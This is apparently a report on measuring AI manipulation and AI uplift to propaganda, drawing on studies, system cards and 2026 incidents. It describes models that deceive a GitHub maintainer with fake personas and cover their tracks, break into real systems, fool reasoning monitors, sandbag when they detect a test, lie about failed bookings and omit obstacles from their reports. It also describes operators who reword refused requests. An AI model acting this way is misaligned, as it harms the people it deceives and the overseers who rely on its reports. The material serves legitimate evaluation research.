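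Real models show even wider gaps. Anthropic (2026) rebuilt a situation in which its model Claude Mythos 5 had attacked real computer systems during a security test. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of the reruns. According to the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), Opus 5 tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions, or to reach a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions during everyday work inside the company. The rate for Mythos 5 was comparable. The two figures cover different acts and neither counts manipulation, but anyone who saw only one would badly misjudge Mythos 5.

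### Why the question of intent can wait

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) offers a way to measure whether a model manipulates unasked without settling whether it can intend anything. It lists four things that definitions of manipulation draw on: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. But it may never act on that incentive, perhaps because training was too short or never produced the behaviour. A developer therefore has to measure a model's propensity by watching what it does, not by inspecting its reward. She can count guilt-trips in a transcript, for example, without deciding whether the model meant to make anyone feel guilty.

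There is still a case for keeping intent in the definition. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) argues that it separates systems that manipulate incidentally, for instance by chance, from systems that manipulate systematically to bring about some outcome. The difference affects how to fix the system. A shopping assistant that drops safety warnings at random needs better summarising, but one that drops them only when they would put a customer off buying has a different and probably worse fault.

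Carroll and colleagues define intent so that a tester can look for it. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about machine minds, and they admit that nobody agrees on what counts as planning. One approach they discuss is to change what an action would achieve and see whether the system adapts.

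In the hall-booking example, the tester could run 300 bookings under the council's petition rule and 300 more after the council has dropped it. If the chatbot pressures users only while the rule is in force, the pressure serves the booking. If it pressures them equally in both sets, the pressure more likely comes from a general habit. Either result is evidence about the cause, and the tester doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot wants anything.

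### Setting up the test

Testers first choose a situation where manipulation would help the model, nobody has asked for it, and the model could also succeed honestly. They should vary the people as well as the task, because a chatbot that is straightforward with confident users may not be straightforward with lonely or dependent ones, and an average over mostly confident users will hide the difference.

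She then tests the model as its developer deploys it, with its safety training and usual instructions in place. Removing refusals, as in a capability test, would change the behaviour she is measuring. A developer may also want to know how the model behaves without the external filters that block dangerous output, since filters can fail. She should report that rate separately.

Before testing, the evaluator has to decide what to count. Counting manipulative cues picks up mild cases, but judges will disagree about some of them. Acts such as creating a false identity are easier to verify but much rarer. The evaluator also has to specify whether the rate is per reply or per conversation. If a model has a 1% chance of manipulating in each reply, independently of the others, about 18% of twenty-reply conversations will contain at least one manipulative reply.

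A test that finds no manipulation still gives an upper bound on how often the model is likely to manipulate. Suppose a tester runs 300 bookings and sees no manipulation. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean bookings in a row would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately the same bound.

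Even if a test finds no cases, an upper bound of 1% means that a chatbot could still manipulate people in up to 10,000 of every million conversations. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without manipulation. The trials also have to vary, because 3,000 repeats of one booking with one imaginary user show only how the model treats that user.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Reading thousands of transcripts is tedious, so testers usually have another model judge them. The judge's errors matter most when manipulation is rare.

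Suppose a model manipulates in 0.1% of its replies, and the judge catches 90% of the manipulative replies but wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. In 100,000 replies, the judge will flag 90 of the 100 manipulative ones and 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags will be correct. A tester who reports the share of flagged replies as the model's manipulation rate will get 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate.

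She can correct for this if she knows the judge's error rates:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (1.089% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%), which is 0.1%. But the result is very sensitive to the false-alarm rate. If she had estimated that rate at 1.05% instead of 1%, the formula would give 0.04%, less than half the true rate. To measure the false-alarm rate that precisely, she would need people to check tens of thousands of non-manipulative replies.

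It is usually easier to have people read everything the judge flagged, which here means 1,089 replies instead of 100,000. That removes the false alarms but doesn't find the manipulative replies the judge missed. To estimate how many it missed, she can plant replies she knows are manipulative and see how many the judge catches, though planted examples may be more blatant than real ones.

The model under test can also mislead the judge. Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the reasoning persuaded them that the attack was taking place in a simulation. A judge that sees only the model's actions and their effects would avoid this error but lose the information in the reasoning.

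### How training can create the tendency

Carroll and colleagues describe two ways a model can learn to manipulate without its designers intending it. Models learn from human writing, some of which is manipulative. Developers also train systems on people's reactions, such as approval, clicks or time spent, and a model can learn to manipulate people to get those reactions, as the companion app did by sounding lonely at goodnight.

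*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of this second route. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, to earn a thumbs-up from users played by other models. The conversations included therapy-style talks, bookings, advice on risky choices and political questions. After each round, the researchers trained the model on the conversations that had earned especially good or bad feedback, then repeated the process with the new version.

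The original model had safety training and behaved acceptably in almost every situation. Within a few rounds, it learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through, since users could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. It encouraged drug use and violence in users who wanted encouragement, and it left out the drawbacks when users were unsure about a harmful choice.

The researchers had assumed that every user would reward such behaviour, which is unrealistic, particularly for therapy. So they repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of users rewarding it. These users' background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and gave them harmful encouragement, while still giving everyone else suitable advice.

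A test on ordinary users could easily miss this. If a model harmed every user in that 2% and nobody else, 300 users chosen at random would include about six victims. If the tester wrote 300 simulated users who were all self-reliant, she would find no harm and report an upper bound of 1% on the rate of harm, even though the model harms every vulnerable person it meets. Standard benchmarks can also miss the problem. Williams and colleagues found that the models trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original model on benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxic language.

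Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to three-quarters of the training data, did little to stop the harmful therapy advice but improved benchmark scores. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which judges found harder to spot. For example, it cast doubt on the weather at their destination.

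The experiment shows that feedback training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often commercial training does so. The users were simulated, the models were small (the largest had 27 billion parameters), and the researchers call the feedback in the advice setting unrealistic. They argue that the conclusion requires only a small minority of real users to reward bad behaviour, which seems plausible.

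The fine-tuning experiment by Chang and colleagues in 2025 suggested that a habit of persuading can spread from harmless topics to others without any user feedback. When the models that Williams and colleagues studied in 2024 wrote out their reasoning before replying, they nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good. In 2026, Anthropic looked for the origins of a similar fault in its commercial models. In the Mythos 5 attack, it found what it calls biased reasoning, in which the model read evidence selectively to justify carrying on.

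Anthropic found no single cause in its training. Biased reasoning appeared during training but did not become more frequent over time, which suggests that the company was not directly rewarding it. Adding more training aimed at good behaviour reduced it. So the idea that models learn bad behaviour from flawed rewards is well supported in small experiments, but it does not yet explain how the large models people use behave.

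### What DarkBench counts

Web designers use the term "dark patterns" for features that steer people against their own wishes, such as a subscription that is hard to cancel. Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to chatbots in *DarkBench*. They wrote 660 prompts in six categories, gave each prompt once to each of 14 models, and had three other models judge the replies. On average, 48% of replies contained the dark pattern the prompt was designed to bring out.

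| Category | What the judges looked for | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when summarising or rephrasing it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a false sense of friendship | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphisation | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
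| Sycophancy | Being dishonest to reinforce the user's views | 13% |

Harmful generation measures compliance, since the user asks for the harmful content. Leaving it out lowers the average only to 47% but changes individual models' results more. GPT-4o, for example, falls from 55% to 50%.

Most of the other categories come closer to unprompted manipulation, but a summary that changes the meaning of a text may simply be a bad summary. A tester would have to check whether the changes consistently favour someone, such as the model's developer. False friendship and invented human feelings fit the definition of manipulation better, because they misrepresent what the user is talking to in a way that could keep her talking.

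The 48% does not estimate how often chatbots manipulate people in everyday use, because Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke the patterns. They note that it is unsurprising when models then show them. They also did not test the chatbots as companies deploy them, because the companies keep their standing instructions private. An overall average also hides large differences between patterns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest average, at 30%, but its rate was 1% for presenting itself as a person and 84% for sneaking. All 14 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

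Akbulut and colleagues object more broadly to benchmarks like DarkBench because manipulation takes two parties and succeeds only if a person changes her mind. This is a good reason not to read DarkBench as a measure of outcome harm, but it matters less for propensity, which concerns how often a model tries to manipulate. Akbulut and colleagues themselves count manipulative cues to measure propensity, since a developer can observe attempts before release.

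### The open-source maintainer

In late July 2026, a model tried to manipulate a real person during a test, although nobody had told it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks, and its *Incident Report* (2026) describes what happened.

In one case, Claude Mythos 5 was running as an agent, meaning it was connected to tools and worked through many steps by itself. It tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project on GitHub, where programmers share software. The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. According to Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical report, one invented user endorsed the change while appearing to be independent. When someone publicly objected, the agent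 edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The attempt failed because a human maintainer refused the code.

AISI had told the agent to solve a security challenge. It had not told the agent to deceive anyone or to leave real people alone. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, as it usually did to see the models' full abilities. The manipulation therefore came from the model, although people had set the goal, so the case is evidence of the model's propensity to manipulate during a task in which it was not asked to persuade anyone.

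Two features of the test make it weaker evidence about other situations. First, the task was itself an attack, and tricking people is a familiar part of hacking. As the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Second, in some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that the challenge had no solution within the rules, which comes close to ordering it to cheat. But AISI says the error cannot be the full explanation, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

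It is also unclear whether the agent thought the maintainers were real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent reasoned that GitHub was probably real, yet apparently treated the maintainers as part of the exercise. AISI calls its own evidence on this mixed. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, told Scientific American that such incidents should be taken very seriously, because agents from several AI developers have repeatedly chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. His point holds even if this agent thought it was playing a game, though its conduct would then be weaker evidence of how it would treat someone it knew to be real.

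The case does not give a reliable rate of unprompted manipulation. AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 tests. One of these tests involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, a rate of 21%. That figure covers all unsanctioned actions, including attempts to plant instructions for other AI systems, and most of the actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

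If we count only the pressure on the maintainer, as one case in 43 runs, and treat the runs as independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 12%. That range applies only to this unusual set-up, and AISI says it cannot tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. Still, the case shows that a model from a widely used developer can engage in sustained manipulation of a real person without being told to. A test that found no manipulation could not have ruled this out.

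### Other incidents from 2026

Anthropic has described four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during security tests. In each, the testers asked the model to retrieve secret information from a target machine and wrongly told it that it had no internet access. Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. An internal research model broke into other parties' accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also broke into other parties' accounts, after it had been unable to abandon its task.

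People set the aim every time, and Anthropic found no sign of any goal beyond the assigned task. The models mainly added a willingness to attack computers. The same is true of two other cases Scientific American describes: OpenAI's agents breached the AI platform Hugging Face, and a Meta model exploited a weakness at another company. These incidents are evidence of recklessness in pursuit of a task, which may well make manipulation more likely when a person stands in the way, but counting them as manipulation would inflate the rate.

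Moon (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI found models fabricating information and hiding from testers. Presenting invented information as fact is deceptive whoever the audience is, but a case counts towards propensity only if nobody told the model to do it.

### What system cards report

Developers now publish some results on unprompted behaviour, though usually in categories broader than manipulation. In its June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic measures resistance to misuse separately from "self-initiated risky behavior", and says that the model improved on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in both, and in sycophancy. Anthropic is right to separate them, because resistance to misuse concerns whether a model complies with harmful requests. But self-initiated risky behaviour includes much besides manipulation, so a better score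 does not show that manipulation became rarer.

Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both newer models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This is closer to manipulation, since an incomplete report can lead a user to accept work she would otherwise have questioned, but it could also be carelessness. A tester could check whether omissions are more common when the user's approval depends on the report than when it doesn't.

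Google DeepMind counts manipulative cues directly, but only in models it has given a persuasive goal. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, includes dark patterns among the 17 indicators in its public tracker of risks from leading models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

The Mythos 5 card shows that a good general result can be far from a guarantee of good behaviour. Before release, Anthropic rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8's. AISI tested the model weeks later, and Anthropic has since acknowledged, in its review of its own four incidents, that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the rules. The earlier rating may have been accurate for every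 situation the company tested. Anthropic has since added such an exercise to its tests, and in the rebuilt scenario Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions roughly 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5.

### When the model recognises a test

All these measurements depend on a model behaving in a test as it would in use. That is becoming less likely as models get better at recognising tests. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI found more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and he suspects that models also recognise tests without showing it.

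The measured rate will be too low if a model behaves better when it detects a test. A model that believes it is in a simulation may also do things it would not do to real people, which would make the rate too high. In Anthropic's reruns, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the 30% figure to the real world.

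But a model that says it is in a simulation might still act the same way if it thought the situation was real. When Anthropic edited the record of the original Mythos 5 attack to make the surroundings look more real, the model acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence that the surroundings were real was unmistakable.

Developers can partly get around the problem by also counting cases in real use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. This depends on monitoring that catches those cases, and Anthropic's experience suggests it can miss some. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that turned out to contain the fourth incident. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million and found no others as severe.

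## Measuring how far a model helps human propagandists

A model's uplift is what a person gains from it over the tools otherwise available. To measure it, a tester has to specify an actor, a task and a comparison. Suppose the campaigner against the road has a month and £5,000 to collect signatures. He would collect 900 with leaflets and volunteers and 1,400 with the model, an uplift of 500. A professional agency with the same budget might go from 3,000 to 3,100, so the same model would give it a fifth of the campaigner's uplift.

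Uplift can also mean getting the same result with fewer resources. If the agency collects its usual 3,000 signatures with half the staff, a study that counts only signatures will show no uplift.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines uplift similarly, as how much more harm people caused with AI than without it, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. It is hard to work out what would have happened without AI. For example, Anthropic says that three Iranian state-aligned operations used its model Claude to produce planning documents that would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. This is plausible, but it is an investigator's judgement, since nobody observed the same people doing the work without Claude.

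### Where a model saves work

An influence operation has several stages, and a model helps with some much more than others. The examples below come from Anthropic's report and two OpenAI reports, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026).

| Stage | What operators asked a model for | What this saves | Reported by |
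|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Campaign plans, staff contracts, sheets for scoring employees' articles | Managers' time | Anthropic |
| Research on targets | A system for profiling voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies | Analysts and programmers | Anthropic |
| Content | Articles in about 20 languages; tweets in batches of exactly 50 | Writers and translators | Anthropic |
| False personas | Messages from invented Chinese immigrants living in the US | Local knowledge, time | OpenAI |
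| Distribution | Code to log in to several social media platforms automatically | Programmers | OpenAI |
| Audience response | Live political chats in the style of a real activist | Staff who can hold the conversation | Anthropic |

The savings are easiest to see in content. A model can write articles in 20 languages, work that an operation previously had to hire people to do. For distribution, a model can write the software that runs a thousand fake accounts, but it can't supply followers or an outlet that people already trust.

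Repeating a message was already easy before AI. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes *CopyPasta* campaigns, which repeatedly post one human-written message from many accounts. A model can reword the message for every account, which makes the posts look more like the views of separate people and harder for platforms to link.

One case in OpenAI's February report comes close to a natural experiment on distribution. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network with a large following on Telegram, generated seven tweets from a single prompt. OpenAI found six on X, each posted by a different account. The most-seen tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least-seen got 57 views from an account with 827 followers. Because the same model wrote both tweets at the same moment, OpenAI reasonably concludes that the accounts'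 followings mattered more than the AI-written text.

### Volume, reach and effect

A simple product shows how savings at different stages add up:

total effect = messages sent × people reached per message × effect per exposure

An exposure is one person seeing one message. Suppose the campaigner publishes 200 posts a day by hand and each reaches 1,000 people, for a total of 200,000 exposures. With a model, he publishes 2,000 posts a day. Platforms respond by removing more of his accounts, so each post reaches only 400 people, but the total is still 800,000 exposures. If one exposure in 10,000 wins a signature, he gets 20 signatures a day by hand and 80 with the model.

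| | Posts | Reach per post | Exposures | Signatures per 10,000 exposures | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1 | 20 |
| More posts, no more persuasive | 2,000 | 400 | 800,000 | 1 | 80 |
| Same number of posts, twice as persuasive | 200 | 1,000 | 200,000 | 2 | 40 |
| Both | 2,000 | 400 | 800,000 | 2 | 160 |

Here the extra volume brings in 60 more signatures a day, while doubling the persuasiveness of each post brings in 20 more. A test of persuasive capability would not detect the gain from volume, because no post is more convincing than before.

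The ranking depends on how strictly platforms enforce their rules. If reach falls to 200 people per post instead of 400, the extra volume helps no more than doubling the persuasiveness would. At 100 people per post the gain disappears, and below that the campaigner would have done better with his original 200 posts.

The product doesn't account for repeated exposure. The 800,000 exposures might be 80,000 people who each see ten posts and can sign only once. But people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, so the tenth post may be more persuasive than the first. The product also gives everyone reached equal weight. One operation that Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates used Claude to write testimony for two speakers at the UN Human Rights Council, where a small audience may matter more than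 a large one on social media.

### The first experiment with real propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence on effect per exposure, the last factor in the product, in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They took six articles that journalists and researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably Iranian or Russian. They had GPT-3, an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT, write three new articles on each subject. For each subject, they gave it a sentence or two stating the original's main point, and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style.

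The researchers surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. Each person rated their agreement with the main claims of four of the six articles without reading anything about them. They then read an article on each of the other two subjects and rated their agreement with the main claims on those subjects.

| What people had read on the subject | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
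| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3's articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, minus two of the 18 that never made the claim | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt improved by a fluent English speaker | 46.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, from the improved prompt, best of three on each subject | 52.7% |

GPT-3 by itself was slightly less persuasive than the propagandists. After either kind of light editing, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

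Only the last row scores higher than the originals, and that lead is probably too large because the researchers used the survey's own results to pick the best article on each subject. The highest of three uncertain scores tends to be high partly by luck. A propagandist would also need to run a survey to know which article to choose, and the original articles were not selected this way.

GPT-3 therefore offered the writers of the original propaganda little or no gain in persuasiveness, so any benefit to them was in saved labour. Goldstein and colleagues say that propagandists could produce such text with limited effort, which seems right, but they did not measure how long the work took or what it cost. They also suggest that propagandists could move staff from writing to building fake accounts and websites, in which case the labour saved on content would later increase the propaganda's reach.

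The originals were a realistic but low benchmark. They contained typos and grammatical errors, and only 38.7% of readers found them trustworthy. A campaign with good English-speaking writers might have gained nothing from GPT-3.

Another experiment from the GPT-3 period found a similarly small difference. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a test by Spitale and colleagues in which 697 people judged whether tweets were true. They were slightly worse at spotting false tweets written by GPT-3 (a score of 0.89) than false tweets written by people (0.92). GPT-3 is now far behind the models that operators use, so neither result is much evidence of the effect per exposure today.

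### A propaganda site before and after

In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DCWeekly.org, a site that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. Until 20 September 2023, the site copied stories almost word for word, mostly from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that, it used a language model to rewrite stories, largely from Fox News and Russian state media, to fit a chosen slant. The researchers could date the switch because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one that credited GPT-3.

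Wack and colleagues analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had during the busier part of the earlier period. They left out the two months before the switch, when output had dropped, because including them would have exaggerated the increase.

They then showed articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from each period, to 880 US adults. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been due to chance, and readers found the site equally credible whichever period the articles came from.

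The operation sent 2.4 times as many messages, and the effect per exposure stayed about the same. The study gives no readership figures, so reach per message is unknown. If average readership per article fell below 42% of its earlier level, the operation's total effect fell.

Wack and colleagues also conclude that the site covered a wider range of topics. Part of their evidence is that the average entropy of its articles, a measure of how evenly each one is spread over 28 topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this only measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site with 28 articles, each purely about a different topic, would score zero. The change in sources is better evidence. Before the switch, the site depended on outlets that already wrote with the slant its operators wanted. Afterwards, they could take an ordinary news report and have the model add the slant.

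That may also explain some of the rise in output. Copying an article takes almost no work, so the site is unlikely to have been short of labour at that stage, but it may have been short of suitable articles. The model may have helped this operation mainly by increasing the number of articles it could use.

The researchers acknowledge that other things inside the operation may have changed at the same time. The news also changed, since Hamas attacked Israel 17 days after the switch. Most of the site's articles were probably filler, meant to make the outlet look real while it planted more than a dozen invented stories. One of those, a false claim that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, and members of the US Congress repeated it. We can't tell from the study whether publishing 2.4 times as much filler helped a story like that to spread.

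### What operators reached in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, from the US research institute Brookings Institution, to rate the influence operations they find. The scale runs from Category One, where content stays in one community on one platform, to Category Six. In its September report, Anthropic rated eight of nine influence operations: one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one in Category Four. It gave no category to the ninth, a group of four accounts whose users wrote for Russian state media.

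A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them. This operation had the largest output but not the largest audience. Anthropic saw little engagement from real readers and rated it Category Two.

The operation rated Category Four broadcast every day on an FM radio station in the Central African Republic. A Russian-speaking operator used Claude to write scripts and posts and to manage the staff. But according to an investigation that Anthropic cites, the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created the station in 2017, years before models like Claude were available. The rating describes the reach of the whole operation, and most of that reach probably did not depend on Claude.

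OpenAI's cases look similar. In February the company placed two operations at the low end of Category Four because news websites in Argentina and several African countries had published some of their articles. Both did poorly on social media, and typical Facebook posts in the Argentinian case drew fewer than ten reactions. In OpenAI's June report, the two Chinese-linked groups that attacked American data centres and tariffs stayed in Category One.

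In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) described a fake think tank with an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the think tank's website. The website relied on older methods, and 34 of the 36 articles that OpenAI checked were copies of work published elsewhere. The posts drew few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI put the operation at the low end of Category Three.

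This case also shows how a model can reduce the skill propagandists need. The operators told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian. OpenAI found no text from its models on the website, where an article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light. A translator who knew German politics or a good language model would have caught the mistake.

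### What reports on banned accounts cannot show

These reports are good evidence of what operators want from a model but much weaker evidence of uplift, because none of them includes a comparison with the same operation run without the model.

The companies' reports also cover only the operations they caught, which leaves out a careful operator who runs a model on his own computers. The published cases aren't a representative sample of the caught operations either. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases rather than typical misuse.

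Low reach is also hard to interpret. Anthropic banned several operators before they could build an audience, so their small audiences may reflect early detection rather than an inability to reach people. Once content leaves its platform, Anthropic has to rely on public sources and other companies to track the operation. Some figures come from the operators, who have reason to exaggerate. One dashboard in the Malaysian operation recorded millions of likes and views on a senior official's account, figures that Anthropic could not verify.

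Even a reliable count of views doesn't show whether anyone changed their mind. Goldstein made this point when he warned Hanks, a journalist at The Debrief, against assuming that a campaign is effective because it uses AI. It would be just as wrong to infer from mostly low ratings that models give propagandists little help. An operation that uses a model to grow from 50 readers to 5,000 has gained a great deal but may still be rated Category Two.

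### Safeguards, rival models and starting skill

A developer's safeguards do little to limit a campaign if the operator can switch to another model that is nearly as good. Suppose an operator can publish 200 posts a day by hand, 1,800 with a free open-weight model (one anyone can download and run) and 2,000 with the best commercial model. The commercial model's uplift is 1,800 posts a day compared with no AI, but only 200 compared with the free model. If refusals and account bans cut the operator's output on the commercial model to 1,500, he will switch to the free model and publish 1,800. The commercial model then provides no uplift over the free one, but the campaign has lost only 200 posts a day.

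A government that wants to know how much propaganda to expect should compare what propagandists can do with AI and without it. A developer deciding whether to release a model should compare it with the models already available, and should update that comparison when a rival releases a better model.

In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. By the user's account, the wider programme employed hundreds of people and ran Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on its own machines. For this actor, ChatGPT's help with planning would have added little. The campaign did badly, as the YouTube videos OpenAI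 found had at most four views and no meme it found on the art site Pixiv had more than 108.

Operators do not always switch to models they can run themselves. The two Chinese-linked groups in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT through virtual private networks, which hide a user's location, even though Chinese models were available. OpenAI says it can't determine why, but the groups may have found ChatGPT better or more convenient. A tester therefore can't assume that an open-weight model of similar quality would be a perfect substitute.

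Refusals often slow an operator down without stopping him. The operator in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. When Claude refused, he turned to claims from anonymous sources. When Claude refused the operator in Malaysia, he proposed milder wording until he could continue building. Some people argue that account monitoring makes a capability threshold for persuasion unnecessary. Monitoring can catch users like these on a company's own service, but it doesn't cover what they do with a downloaded model.

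How much a model helps a propagandist, and in what way, depends on what the propagandist could already do. In Bangladesh, a single operator with 29 Claude accounts and a custom program produced at least 1,500 fake headlines and 300 false stories for rural audiences, and scheduled YouTube videos a month ahead. One person could hardly have kept that up without a model. A state broadcaster already has editors and an audience, so a model mostly saves its staff time.

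Models may most help people who would not otherwise have started producing propaganda. C. Shawn Eib, head of investigations at the disinformation-detection company Alethea, told Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) that generative AI is lowering the cost of entry, so many more firms can offer influence services. Alethea sells protection against such firms, so it has an interest in the claim. But a study that recruits only experienced propagandists would miss any such newcomers.

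### Randomising the persuaders

A test of persuasive capability randomly assigns audiences to talk to a model or not, but a study of uplift has to randomise the people doing the persuading. A researcher might recruit 60 campaign workers, give them all the same brief, budget and two-week deadline, and let a randomly chosen half use the model. The others could use whatever they normally would, including search engines, translation software and freelance writers. The researcher would then record the hours and money each worker spent and measure how their material changed the views of a randomly chosen audience.

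A third group using an open-weight model would show what the new model adds to tools that anyone can already download. Unlike in a capability test, the workers should use the new model with its safeguards on and be free to reword requests it refuses, because real operators work under those conditions. To cover the risk that someone steals the model or gets around its safeguards, the researcher can add a group that uses it without them.

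Such a study needs many workers as well as many readers. If 60 workers of widely varying talent produce the material that 6,000 people read, the estimate of uplift is nearly as uncertain as one based on 60 observations. Two unusually gifted writers in one group could account for much of the difference between the groups.

Reach is the hardest factor to test without deceiving people. A researcher can run an openly labelled campaign for something harmless, such as joining a public library, and count how many people it reaches. But it would be unethical to build a network of fake accounts to find out how quickly platforms remove them, so that figure has to come from the platforms.

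Two studies come close to this design. Goldstein and colleagues had a fluent English speaker improve GPT-3's prompts and a person discard its failed outputs, which resembles how a propagandist would work with a model. But the editors were members of the research team, and there was no comparison group of editors who worked the same number of hours without the model. In the 2026 experiments with elite debaters, practising with the model barely improved their results. But they then had to argue without it, whereas a propagandist would use it while working.

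## Whether one measurement can stand in for another

Measuring capability, propensity and uplift takes three different experiments, so a developer could save a lot of time and money if one result predicted the others. In March 2026, Google DeepMind published the most direct evidence on whether it does. Akbulut and colleagues tested the company's model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people and measured how often the model used manipulative cues and how much people's beliefs and behaviour changed.

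### Nine studies in three countries

The nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with participants in the UK, the US and India. Everyone first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the public policy studies, for example, each British participant rated one of three proposals, such as ending a tax break for private schools. The researchers then divided people at random into three groups of roughly equal size:

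- One group read six information cards that all favoured the same side.
- Another group talked to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a covert goal, such as turning the participant against the proposal, and orders to pursue it with specified manipulative cues.
- The remaining group talked to the model when it had a covert goal but no orders to use the cues. Its instructions also told it not to deceive people or make up information.

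The cards were also one-sided, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to biased written material. The model's total effect on people who had read nothing would probably be larger.

Afterwards, the researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who started at the midpoint or on the model's side moved at least half the remaining distance to the model's end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone who started on the other side crossed the midpoint.

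They also offered each person two actions, only one of which cost money. In public policy, people could sign a petition and donate part of a £3 bonus. In finance, they split an imaginary £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a £1 bonus on their choice. In health, they chose between two food supplements, then could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial supply. The researchers had invented the funds, supplements and charities, and told participants so at the end.

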